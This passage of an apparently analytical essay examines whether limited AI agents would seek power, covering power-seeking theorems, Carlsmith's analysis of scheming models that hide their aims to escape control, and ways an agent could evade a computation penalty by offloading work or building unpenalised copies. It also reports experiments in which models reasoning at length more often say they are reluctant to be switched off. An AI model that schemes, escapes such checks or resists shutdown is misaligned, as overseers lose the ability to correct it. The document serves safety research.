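Turner and colleagues also describe how thinking changes an agent's power. They replace the optimal policy in their definition of POWER with the best policy the agent knows. Their example has five end states, two of them almost impossible to find. An agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 at the start. This rises to 3/4 once the agent can reach the three easy end states, and would be 5/6 if it could reach all five. An agent can gain power just by learning what it can do, without taking anything from anyone.

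### How fast thinking is getting cheaper

The figure of a thirteenth comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which estimates for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents. If the cost of the search in the example fell 13-fold a year, it would drop from 0.02 to 0.015 in about six weeks, which would be enough to make the search worthwhile.

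This is only a rough guide to the cost of such a search, partly because the rate depends on the task. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Costs fell fastest for scores that models had only just reached, at 75-fold a year, compared with 4.7-fold a year two years later. The guide is also rough because test questions have known answers, whereas an agent that thinks of a plan for gaining power has to judge for itself whether the plan would work.

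The rate at which prices fall also depends on how economists measure it. Zhu (*The Price of Intelligence*, 2026) compared prices across the market, including expensive models, and adjusted them for each model's capability. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. At that rate, the search would take about seven months to become worthwhile. Zhu found no clear fall in the adjusted price of a completed task, but the data included only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI identified as the cheapest for their level of performance. That is too few to test Epoch AI's estimate.

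The price a user pays for tokens also may not matter to the agent. If the agent's goal doesn't include the user's bill, it may treat time as the only drawback of thinking. If a deadline limits its thinking, cheaper tokens won't help it unless they also come faster. Newer models may be more likely to find a plan that uses power, which would make a search worthwhile even if it took as much time and money as before.

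### Ideas that need no search

A language model may not have to search for the idea of gaining power, because its training text includes novels about coups, histories of monopolies and essays on what AI systems might do. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines whether a model might do well in training in order to gain power later, and notes that a model may get this idea from the literature on the subject, perhaps from that report.

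An experiment suggests that such reading affects what models choose. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on different collections of text. They told the models that they were AI assistants and gave them thousands of questions, each with two possible actions. One action was acceptable, and the other would help with many harmful goals, for example by protecting the model or getting it resources.

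A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. When the researchers replaced about 9% of the text to remove most writing about AI, the figure fell to 31%. When they instead added invented documents about AI systems that behaved well, it fell to 9%. Training text can therefore make a model more or less likely to choose a bid for power. But the questions spelled out both actions, so the results don't show whether a model would produce the harmful one without being shown it.

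An agent that remembers a general idea still has to fill in the details and check them before it has a plan. Most people know that robbers sometimes tunnel into bank vaults, for example, but they would need to do a lot of work to find out whether they could tunnel into a particular one.

Searching for a plan can still be worthwhile if the agent remembers an idea from its training text. If the idea has a 30% chance of leading to a workable plan, checking it is worth 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045. This is more than the 0.02 the agent gives up by searching, which was too much when the chance of success was 10%. The argument that searching takes too much effort is therefore strongest for plans that are both new and complicated, and weak for familiar steps such as asking for more access or copying files to another machine.

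### Charging an agent for thinking

If the effort of thinking can keep an agent from looking for power, designers could add a penalty for thinking. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* proposes that an AI agent's goal should include a penalty for the computation it uses to choose its actions. The agent would still maximise, but, like the ticket buyer, it would often do best to take the first plan above some threshold. The essay points out that researchers already train some neural networks with a similar penalty. In a method by Alex Graves, for instance, a network determines how long it computes, and training penalises it for the time it takes.

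A penalty for computation might even lead an agent to switch itself off. The essay describes an agent that has to solve a series of puzzles, each harder than the last. Once it has solved the easy ones and checked its answers, the penalty for further computation outweighs anything it could gain. The agent then does best to compute as little as possible, which could mean shutting down, so survival would no longer help it achieve its goal.

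The main difficulty is defining the penalty for computation so that the agent can't avoid it. If the penalty covers only the agent's own processor, the agent can have a program on another machine do its thinking. Thorstad mentions a simple agent that got around its designers' intentions in a similar way. Its reward depended on how few dry tomato plants were visible, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the plants.

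A reader of the essay suggested that the agent could also avoid the penalty on thinking by building a copy of itself that lacks the penalty, because the agent aims to limit only its own thinking. Designers could try to extend the penalty to every helper and successor, but they would have to avoid penalizing the agent for all the thinking that people do in future. According to the essay, such a rule would be very difficult to write.

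The essay's answer is that even a badly defined charge has some protection, because the agent has to search for a way round it and the charge discourages searching. If many good ordinary plans are available, the agent will probably settle on one of those first. However, it chooses plans repeatedly and needs to escape the charge only once. If its chance of escaping is 1% at each step, its chance of escaping at least once is 63% within 100 steps and more than 99% within 500.

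After behaving moderately for a long time, the agent might then become a full maximiser within a few steps, because a partial escape makes further escape more likely. Suppose its plans are like the tickets, equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and all those worth more than 0.98 involve moving computation to where the charge doesn't apply. If the charge is 0.02 per plan, the agent takes the first plan worth at least 0.8, so it has a 10% chance of taking one that escapes the charge. If a partial escape reduces the charge to 0.005, the agent's threshold rises to 0.9 and the chance to 20%. At a charge of 0.0002, the threshold is 0.98, so the agent keeps searching until it finds a plan that escapes.

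A penalty on computation might have unwanted effects even if the agent can't avoid it. Designers would find it hard to separate the computation used to choose a plan from that used to carry it out, so they would probably have to penalise both. This would favour plans that are simple to carry out, which can still do a lot of harm. A penalty high enough to make the agent mild might also make it much less useful. The essay presents the idea as a direction for research, and its author doesn't expect a straightforward version to keep real agents mild.

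### Gains that come late

An agent may ignore power because its benefits often come late and the agent cares little about the distant future, contrary to premise 2. An agent that does care about the distant future may still be unable to predict that far ahead, contrary to premise 3.

Imagine an agent that can give up 2 points now to gain control of some machines, which would earn it 10 points in 20 steps' time. Its model of the world has a 10% chance of being wrong at each step, and a single error would ruin the plan. The plan then has a 12% chance of working, so it is worth 1.2 points, less than the 2 points the agent would give up. If the chance of error were 5% per step, the plan would work 36% of the time and be worth 3.6 points, and the agent would carry it out.

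A 10% chance of failure at each step lowers the value of a late reward as much as a discount factor of 0.9. A patient agent with a poor model may therefore turn down power as an impatient one would. But this changes as the model improves, as does the best planning horizon.

Patience also affects whether an agent would resist shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (2026) discusses three theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents with a shutdown button. Agents that meet seemingly modest conditions will often try to stop someone from pressing the button, or sometimes try to get it pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so. Patience can strengthen this incentive, but it also makes an agent more useful, so designers may not want to remove it.

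Even an impatient agent has some reason to keep its options open. Turner and colleagues' theorems on this point hold at every discount rate, so a short horizon doesn't remove the tendency altogether. It can make the tendency very weak, though. Consider an agent that has to go through one of two doors. It gets a reward as it goes through, and one step later it gets another, after which nothing more happens. Behind the first door it can choose between two rewards, while behind the second there is only one. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the probability that the first door is better is

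$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{6} - \frac{\gamma^2}{20}$$

With a $\gamma$ of 0.9, this is about 61%. It is less than 52% with a $\gamma$ of 0.1 and exactly half with a $\gamma$ of 0. The first door is never the less likely choice, as we would expect from the theorems, but a very impatient agent would choose it only slightly more often than the other.

Keeping options open can also be harmless. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Most goals give the robot a reason not to break the vase immediately, because it could never undo the damage. The more worrying claims in their paper are about patient agents. The result on avoiding shutdown is about long-run average reward, and the conjecture about accumulating resources is about values of $\gamma$ close to 1. The theorems that hold at every discount rate require a close match between the agent's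 options, a condition that Turner and colleagues describe as hard to satisfy.

An impatient agent might still seek power, but of a different kind. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* suggests that agents with low discount factors might gather power that is useful soon, while patient ones gather power for the long term. An agent with ten minutes to finish a calculation has no use for savings or political influence, but it could gain by taking processor time from other programs or blocking an update that would interrupt it.

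The theorems are relevant mainly to premise 2, because they assume that an agent, however impatient, works out the best policy for its goal. An agent that can't predict more than a few steps ahead might not notice that a door will lock behind it. That the theorems hold at every discount rate therefore doesn't answer the objection that an agent with a poor model won't find the plans in which power helps.

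### Reasoning that training may remove

Training might also remove the reasoning that leads a model to seek power. Carlsmith considers a model that does well in training only because it wants power later. On each task, it would have to work out that doing well serves its long-term goal and check whether it had a good opportunity to escape human control. A model that just wants to do the task well needs none of this reasoning, so it can use all its computation for the task. If training favours models that do more with the same computation, it should favour the one that just wants to do the task.

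Carlsmith roughly estimates how much extra computation a model would need to work out why it should do well in training. If a network can perform up to 10,000 computations in sequence before it produces an output, and it uses ten of them for this reasoning, that is about 0.1% of the total. A power-seeking model might have an advantage, because almost any long-term goal would give it a reason to do well in training. Training could therefore arrive at a goal that is very simple to represent. But Carlsmith estimates that a simpler goal would save no more than about 0.0001% of the network's weights, and guesses that the extra reasoning matters more.

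Carlsmith also suggests that a model might do better if it cared about the task itself. He compares two people who stack bricks in the desert for a million years, one because he loves stacking bricks and the other because he will be paid at the end and wants to buy paperclips. The first would probably be better at it. Carlsmith gives this comparison little weight, since people often work well for purely practical reasons.

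He also gives limited weight to the 0.1%. Training may not be precise enough to respond to such a small difference, and other factors could easily matter more, such as how much room the model has to write out its reasoning or how early its developers stop training. The estimate also depends on the model repeating the reasoning every time, but the model might instead store the conclusion that it should do well, or reason in parallel with its work on the task.

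Whether a model has a chance to escape can change, so the model can't as easily check once and store the answer. Carlsmith compares this check to deciding whether to commit a crime in a country where the police watch everyone and keep setting traps. But a model much more capable than its overseers may recognise the traps easily.

After weighing these and many other considerations, Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that gaining power for itself or other AI systems would be a substantial part of a model's reason for doing well in training. His estimate was for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than people, understands its situation, and was trained by standard methods on varied, long tasks. He expected the risk to be higher for more powerful models.

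Developers may be able to make the extra reasoning a greater disadvantage. If a model uses ten computations to think about its long-term goal, that is 0.1% of 10,000 but 10% of 100, so it would lose much more under severe time pressure. Developers could also make it plan in writing that people can read, set traps that are harder to recognise, or train it on shorter tasks. Carlsmith warns that such measures mustn't make training much less effective, and that some come close to using less capable models.

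## How limited planning could strengthen the argument

Limits on planning can also give an agent reasons to seek power that would not apply to an unlimited agent. A limited agent may even gather resources or do damage without planning to.

### Computing power as a resource

Computation differs from other things that help with almost any goal because it helps only agents that are short of it. An agent with unlimited computation already chooses as well as it can, so a faster computer would not help it. A bounded agent could often choose better with more computing power. Whatever its goal, it therefore has a reason to get more if it can and if the better choices are worth more than the effort.

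*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives a version of POWER based on the best policy an agent knows, which lets us put numbers on this. Suppose each option is worth a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has to examine an option to learn its value. If it examines $n$ options and takes the best, it gets $n/(n+1)$ on average.

| How many options the agent can examine | Expected value with 3 options | Expected value with 10 options |
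|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| All of them | 0.75 | 0.91 |

A perfect agent gains 0.16 from having ten options instead of three. An agent that can examine only three gains nothing from the other seven, unless it can tell in advance which ones look promising. But with ten options, the limited agent gains 0.11 from being able to examine six instead of three. A perfect agent would gain nothing from the extra computation. So limits on computation make extra options worth less and extra computation worth more.

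A bounded agent has little reason to protect options it will never examine, which partly weakens the case that agents will keep their options open. However, options and computing power make each other more valuable. An agent that expects a faster computer next month has a reason to keep options it can't yet examine, and an agent that has just gained many new options has a reason to want a faster computer.

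The thesis repeats a well-known example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. He imagined an AI system that turns the whole planet into computers to improve its chance of proving a mathematical conjecture. Only a bounded agent would do this, because an agent with unlimited computation could check every possible proof without building more computers.

The effort of searching for plans does little to keep an agent from getting more computation, because the agent doesn't need a long search to think of asking for a larger budget or starting its program on a second machine.

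One reply is that the benefit of more computation often shrinks quickly. When there are plenty of options, an agent that can examine 100 of them expects a value of 0.990, and doubling its computing power would raise this only to 0.995. If each doubling reduced the value by 0.01, the agent should stop once it could examine about 50 options. Many everyday tasks are probably like this, such as planning a delivery route, where a slightly better result wouldn't justify taking over a data centre.

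The reply doesn't work for tasks where success is rare and worth a lot. Suppose one candidate proof in a million is correct and the agent has time to check 1,000. Its chance of success is about 0.1%, and doubling its computing power would double that chance. Each of the next several doublings would nearly double it again. Minsky's example and much scientific research are of this kind.

Another reply is that an agent can get computing power without taking it from anyone. A company that rents more servers isn't seeking power over people, and neither is an AI agent that asks for more servers and accepts a refusal. The need for computation strengthens premise 1 of the power argument, that power would help with most goals, but it doesn't establish premise 5, that the agent will seek enough power to disempower people.

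### Judging a position by its resources

Like Simon's chess player, a bounded agent usually has to estimate how good its position is at the point where its search stops. In many tasks, counting resources and freedom of movement is a good simple method. An agent that judges positions this way may gather resources without a plan for using them.

The American mathematician Claude Shannon described such a method for chess. He calculated that a machine that examined one line of play every microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move by searching to the end of the game. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) therefore proposed that the program search a few moves ahead and score each resulting position. A queen counts for 9 points, a rook for 5, a bishop or knight for 3 and a pawn for 1. The program subtracts half a point for each badly placed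 pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move the player has, so ten extra moves count as much as a pawn. It then subtracts the opponent's total.

A perfect player wouldn't need these points, because for such a player every position is a win, a draw or a loss. As Shannon noted, the smallest winning advantage is then as good as checkmate on the next move. But a limited player who is already winning still has good reason to want another queen, because it makes a later mistake less likely to lose the game.

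Statistics from master games support counting legal moves. *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950) looked at 78 games that one player had won by the 40th move. On average, the winners had more legal moves than the losers, and their advantage grew as the game went on. In another 380 games, neither side had won any pieces by the 20th move, and White's results improved roughly in proportion to White's advantage in legal moves. But the method predicted single games poorly. Random guessing scored 89 errors per hundred games, counting legal moves alone scored 63, and counting both legal moves and pieces scored 55.

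The paper ends by suggesting the same might be true of many other contests, "from draughts to war". In chess, the difference between the two sides' available moves matters, so a player gains as much by taking away ten of the opponent's moves as by gaining ten. Checkmate leaves the opponent with no legal moves. An agent that had learned to judge by this difference, and applied it to people, would have a reason to restrict their options even if its own stayed the same.

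### Empowerment

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) turned freedom of movement into a measure that applies to any agent. They were thinking partly of the board game Othello, where players do better on average if they have more moves available. They argued that money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's social rank and the sugar around a bacterium are all valuable because each gives the agent more options.

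An agent's empowerment is the largest amount of information that its actions could carry to its own senses. In symbols, it is

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A; S)$$

where $A$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $S$ is what the agent senses afterwards, and $I(A;S)$ is how much $S$ would tell someone about $A$, in bits. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of situations that the agent could reach in $n$ steps and tell apart.

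Suppose an agent on a grid can move one square in any of four directions or stay where it is. In five steps on open ground, it can reach 61 squares, so its empowerment is about 5.9 bits. At the closed end of a long corridor, it can reach only 6 squares, which gives 2.6 bits. If the agent is dead, every sequence of actions leads to the same result, so its empowerment is zero.

An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore avoid dying and getting trapped, even though nobody has given it a goal. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) applied the idea to a pole hinged to a moving cart. The program had no instruction to keep the pole upright, which is the usual task, and chose its pushes only to increase empowerment. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) lists pole balancing among the problems that such programs can solve.

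Salge and colleagues explain the purpose of the measure by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes without imagining their future life with and without one. They have a general preference for being prepared, which saves them from having to predict what they will need. This preference mainly helps agents that can't predict well.

The measure also shows how an agent could seek power without meeting premise 3, that it finds the plans in which power helps. The agent in the earlier example wouldn't give up 2 points for machines, because its predictions were too unreliable for a plan to use them later. If it plans just one step ahead but uses a rule that machines are worth 3 points, because they usually were in its training, it gives up the 2 points without ever considering what to do with the machines. Without the rule, its short horizon would have kept it from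 taking them.

### How far such rules reach

An agent may apply its rules only to tasks similar to the ones where it learned them. A chess program that values queens doesn't value money, and a program that gathers wood from habit may ignore other materials. Shannon warned that chess principles hold only on average, and that his scores for positions are meaningless in the middle of an exchange, when one player is a queen ahead for a single move. A rule about machines that works well on a company's servers may be useless in a dispute over who controls the company, or may never be applied there.

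Even a general measure like empowerment can be a poor guide to what an agent needs. Klyubin and colleagues noted that an agent living in darkness would keep the ability to produce a flash of light it could see, even if the flash had no use. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent that maximised empowerment would also pass up a goal if reaching it meant having fewer options. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* adds that the usual version of the measure depends on an arbitrary choice of horizon. The usual version also counts only where the agent could be at the end of that horizon, so it ignores what the agent could choose on the way.

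*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment with a measure of how likely a person would be to reach each of a set of goals if she tried. It describes a hypothetical assistant that tries to increase a person's power. If the assistant maximises her empowerment, it may prefer controls that affect many irrelevant things to controls that would let her reach every goal she might have. For example, a panel with 1,000 colours of light gives her about 10 bits of empowerment, while one with buttons for heat, food and help gives her only 1.6.

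They also calculated these two measures and a third, how much someone could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. In randomly generated environments, the scores tended to rise and fall together, but the measures ranked the same situation highest only about half the time. A rule that favours influence in general may therefore lead an agent to gather a lot of influence that doesn't help it, and the agent might do better without the rule. In that case, training that rewards results would tend to weaken the rule, at least on the tasks the training covers.

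Language models could have more general rules than a chess program, because their training covers many tasks and includes much advice about saving money and keeping options open. Experiments are needed to test whether they act on such rules. Empowerment shows that an agent can seek power without any further goal, but not that ordinary training produces such agents.

### Agents that don't choose the best option

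The 2021 theorems on power-seeking are about optimal policies, which bounded agents rarely follow. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a similar result for many agents that choose imperfectly.

Their main example is a simplified game of Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish with either an apple or a cherry. Suppose the three endings have the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible arrangements. The probability of ending with a fruit depends on the value of death and on how the agent chooses:

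| Value of death | Maximiser | Noisy chooser | Satisficer | Best of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.7% | 50% | 44% |
| 5 | 100% | 99.3% | 50% | 67% |
| 0 | 100% | over 99.9% | 100% | 89% |

Each row covers two of the six arrangements, since the apple and the cherry can swap values. The maximiser takes the ending with the highest value. The noisy chooser picks an ending worth $u$ with probability proportional to $e^u$, so it usually takes the best one but sometimes picks a worse one. The satisficer picks at random among the endings worth at least 3. The last agent is a simple model of an agent with little time to search. It considers two endings at random, possibly the same one twice, and takes the better.

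The maximiser, the noisy chooser and the best-of-two agent are each more likely to survive than to die in four of the six arrangements, and more likely to die in the other two. The satisficer is more likely to survive in two arrangements and equally likely to survive or die in the other four. So for all four agents, including those that choose imperfectly, more arrangements favour survival than death.

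Turner and Tadepalli call the property behind this result retargetability. Let $\theta$ be the setting that determines what the agent aims for, such as the values of the three endings. Let $f(A \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the agent ends up somewhere in a set of outcomes $A$, and $f(B \mid \theta)$ the same for another set $B$. Here $A$ contains only death, and $B$ contains the apple and the cherry. The agent's way of choosing is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ ways if there are $n$ rearrangements $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ of the setting such that, whenever $f(A \mid \theta) > f(B \mid \theta)$,

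$$f(B \mid \phi_i \cdot \theta) > f(A \mid \phi_i \cdot \theta) \quad \text{for every } i$$

Whenever the agent's settings make it favour $A$, each of the $n$ rearrangements of those settings would make it favour $B$. The rearranged settings must also be possible for the agent, and no two of them may be the same, even if they come from different original settings.

The theorem is that, among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least $n$ times as many favour $B$ as favour $A$. For the proof, let $k$ be the number of rearrangements that favour $A$. Each of them gives $n$ rearrangements that favour $B$, and all $nk$ of these are different, so at least $nk$ rearrangements favour $B$.

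For the maximiser in Pac-Man, two settings favour death. In both, death is worth 10, and the apple and cherry are worth 5 and 0 in either order. Swapping the value of death with that of either fruit makes the agent survive. Applying each swap to both settings gives the other four settings, all of which favour survival. With 500 fruits instead of two, at least 500 times as many settings would favour survival as death.

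Turner and Tadepalli proved that this holds for any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options. So this kind of power-seeking tendency doesn't require enough computation to find the best plan, and a designer can't remove it just by making the agent satisfice.

### What retargetability leaves out

The theorem is general because it requires very little of an agent. An agent that picks one of the three endings at random survives two times in three, whatever the endings are worth. An agent that always takes the ending with the lowest value also survives in four of the six arrangements. Both are retargetable, although the random agent doesn't aim for anything and the other works against its own values. They usually survive because two of the endings have fruit and only one has death.

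The theorem only counts settings, but a designer who wants to know what a particular trained agent will do needs to know which setting it has. Thorstad's objection to counting goals also applies here, because training doesn't choose a setting at random. Turner and Tadepalli add that a trained agent need not pursue the reward used to train it.

The theorem also assumes that an agent can reach the ending it chooses. Even the random agent picks only its ending at random, and then acts skillfully enough to reach it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. A bounded agent may know which ending it wants and still be unable to reach it.

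They illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. The game can end on far more screens if the player leaves the first room, so an agent that could reach any screen would leave under most reward functions. But DQN, a well-known learning program from 2015, never found its way out. Changing the rewards for the treasure couldn't make it leave, so it wasn't retargetable in this way.

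The case is different for an agent that can explore just three more rooms. It can finish with a key or nothing if it stays in the first room, but if it leaves, it can also get a sword. If every item has a positive reward and no two rewards are equal, the agent stays only when the key is worth more than the sword. Swapping those two rewards then makes it leave.

Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, because people want methods that can teach an agent many different tasks. They speculate that sufficiently advanced training will therefore produce agents that seek power under most reward functions. An agent that can't work out how to gain power is safe in this respect only while it remains unskilled.

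Retargetability therefore makes premise 3 easier to meet, but the premise is still necessary. The agent doesn't have to find the best plan, but it must be able to reach the outcomes that require power. The theorem supports premise 4, that the agent chooses such plans, only if its actual goal is one of the many that favour power.

### Harm from too little thought

A bounded agent can also do harm because it stopped thinking too soon. Suppose an AI agent needs more machines for a long calculation and finds some that seem to be idle. There is a 5% chance that a hospital is using them to schedule operations, in which case taking them would do 100 points of harm. Checking would lose the agent 1 point, and other machines would work just as well.

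Checking would prevent 5 points of harm on average, so someone who counted the harm in full would check. An agent that gave other people's losses a tenth of their proper weight would value the check at only 0.5 points and take the machines without checking. By its own values, it would be right to stop thinking. But it would leave the machines alone if it knew that the hospital needed them, because the harm would count for 10 points and it would lose nothing by using other machines.

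In this example, a smaller penalty for thinking makes the agent safer, because the agent would check if the penalty for checking fell below 0.5 points. A smaller penalty had the opposite effect on the agent that was deciding whether to search for a plan that uses power. Raising the penalty for thinking may therefore prevent one kind of harm and increase another.

It is unclear whether the agent is seeking power when it takes the hospital's machines. It is gathering resources because they help with its goal, but it doesn't mean to take anything from the hospital, and the power argument is about agents that seek power over people because that power is useful to them. One test is to tell the agent who needs the machines. If it gives them back, it was careless. If it understands and keeps them, nothing it values outweighs their usefulness to it, which is what premise 4 describes. The same question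 arises about the AI agents that broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026.

Other careless harm involves no gain in power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* describes a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment and a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge as it crosses a room. The thesis mainly concerns robots whose designers forgot to penalise such damage. Such a robot might foresee the damage and not care, in which case more thought wouldn't prevent it, but more thought would help a robot that cared about the equipment and hadn't worked out that its arm would hit it.

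The thesis also proposes a remedy for both damage and power-seeking, which is to reward an agent for its task but penalise it for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. Breaking equipment lowers that ability and gathering power raises it, so the penalty discourages both. Agents given this penalty behaved cautiously in simple simulated worlds, even when the researchers generated the other goals at random. However, an agent that plans its actions can avoid only the changes it predicts, so it may still do damage it doesn't foresee.

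Careless harm can be as serious as harm from power-seeking if nobody can undo it. An agent that binds itself to a threat after little thought, as in a commitment race, could start a disastrous conflict without wanting power for its own sake or planning far ahead.

People could also lose power without any agent seeking it. The thesis describes a scenario in which thousands of AI systems, each with a narrow purpose, compete for people's money and attention as social media does now. People find these systems hard or impossible to get rid of and eventually lose control of the future. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a similar worry, that people may give up control to AI systems in many small, seemingly unremarkable steps. Neither case requires an agent that meets premises 2 to 4. Evidence that AI systems plan poorly would therefore weaken the power argument without making these outcomes less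 likely.

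## What longer thinking does to the behaviour of current models

More thinking could help an agent find plans for gaining power, or help it notice that it is about to do harm. Researchers can test which effect is stronger in current language models by varying how much the models reason and seeing how their behaviour changes.

More reasoning usually makes models more capable and more robust. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) cite several studies that found this, some of them from OpenAI. They also looked for exceptions, and built tasks on which the leading models of 2025 did worse the longer they reasoned.

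### Longer reasoning and worse answers

Gema and colleagues compared short and long reasoning in two ways. In the controlled tests, they told the model how much to think, with instructions such as "think harder" and a token limit. In the natural tests, they let the model decide how long to think, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. The controlled tests come closer to showing that length causes mistakes. The natural tests can't show this by themselves, because a model may write more when it is already confused.

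In the simplest task, the model reads that it has, say, an apple and an orange, reads some irrelevant sentences about probabilities, and then has to count its fruit. The answer is always 2. In both kinds of test, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time when it reasoned briefly, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. The drop was much larger for the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1. With five irrelevant sentences, its accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. R1's accuracy dropped this way only in the natural tests, not when the researchers told it to think longer, so its long answers may have been a sign of confusion rather than its cause.

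OpenAI's o3 was harder to distract, but familiar puzzles misled it more easily. One question states that in a room of $n$ people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models tended to treat it as the well-known birthday problem and start on a complicated solution. o3 did better when the researchers disguised the puzzle with irrelevant sentences. The question's wording had apparently determined how much o3 reasoned about it.

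The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what goes wrong. In the counting task, they often considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant details, as if they had to use everything in the question. In their shortest answers to logic puzzles, the models worked through the clues in order, while in their longest they kept trying new arrangements and doubting deductions they had already made. Game-playing agents had similar trouble when they replanned at every step.

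In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. The longer Claude Opus 4 reasoned, the more weight it gave to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. The problem largely disappeared when the question included some other students' habits and grades. This data helped the model more than longer reasoning did, just as the web agents gained more from another look at a page than from another round of reasoning.

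Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to make models fail, so the results don't show how often longer reasoning does harm in ordinary use. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned.

### Asking a model whether it minds being switched off

Gema and colleagues also used 15 sets of questions meant to reveal attitudes that could make an AI system dangerous. One set is about being switched off. In one example, people tell the model that they have built a better assistant and decided to unplug this one, and the model has to answer that it either is or is not okay with this.

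| Model | Accepts being switched off, least reasoning | Accepts being switched off, most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 47% |
| o3 | 72% | 76% |
| DeepSeek R1 | about 71–72% | about 71–72% |

When Claude Sonnet 4 didn't reason first, it tended to write that it had no sense of self-preservation. When it could reason for up to 16,384 tokens, it often wrote that it was reluctant to lose the chance to help people. It also often questioned whether this reluctance was real or only simulated.

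A model that seems safe when it answers quickly may give more worrying answers when it reasons at length, so testers should try both.

The answers are weak evidence that the model would resist being switched off. The question gives it no task that a shutdown would interrupt and no way to prevent a shutdown, so objecting has no downside. Claude Sonnet 4's remarks about helping people resemble the power argument's reason for avoiding shutdown, but the model may have been writing what a thoughtful AI character would say in a story.

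The trend was also not general, since results on most of the other sets were flat or noisy. Gema and colleagues focused on this set because it had the clearest pattern, and with 15 sets and several models, a few trends could appear by chance. On questions about accepting correction, several models gave less acceptable answers with reasoning than without it, but reasoning for longer made little further difference. This comparison uses the same models with and without reasoning, but it covers only what they say, so it doesn't test whether reasoning makes a model more likely to seek power when it has real tools.

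A figure like 47% needs careful interpretation, even as a record of what a model says. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about disconnection many times and got a different response almost every time. The model may not have a settled preference that more reasoning could reveal.

### Mistakes that differ from one attempt to the next

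Hägele and colleagues asked whether AI models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. The difference matters for the power argument because an agent that takes power through a long plan has to keep pursuing the same goal.

They split a model's error into two parts. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 13, while another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Each is off by 3 every time, so each has an average squared error of 9. The first model's average answer is 13, so all its error is bias, meaning a consistent tendency in one direction. The second model's average answer is 10, which is correct, so all its error is variance, meaning that its answers scatter around their average. In general,

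$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Hägele and colleagues then define error-incoherence as variance's share of the total error over a set of questions:

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}$$

It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. Most of their tests don't have numerical answers, so they used versions of bias and variance that suit multiple-choice questions and software tests.

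They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, on repairing software, and on some of the safety questions that Gema and colleagues used. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. When they grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them, the groups with longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence. Software repairs that took more actions also had higher error-incoherence.

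Larger models were not reliably more consistent in their mistakes. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, so size improved their knowledge of where to go more than their reliability in getting there.

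Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to pursue. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget on the science questions made them more accurate, and it slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives a model more opportunity to correct its mistakes. But the drop in error-incoherence was much smaller than the difference between answers on which a model happened to reason briefly and those on which it reasoned at length.

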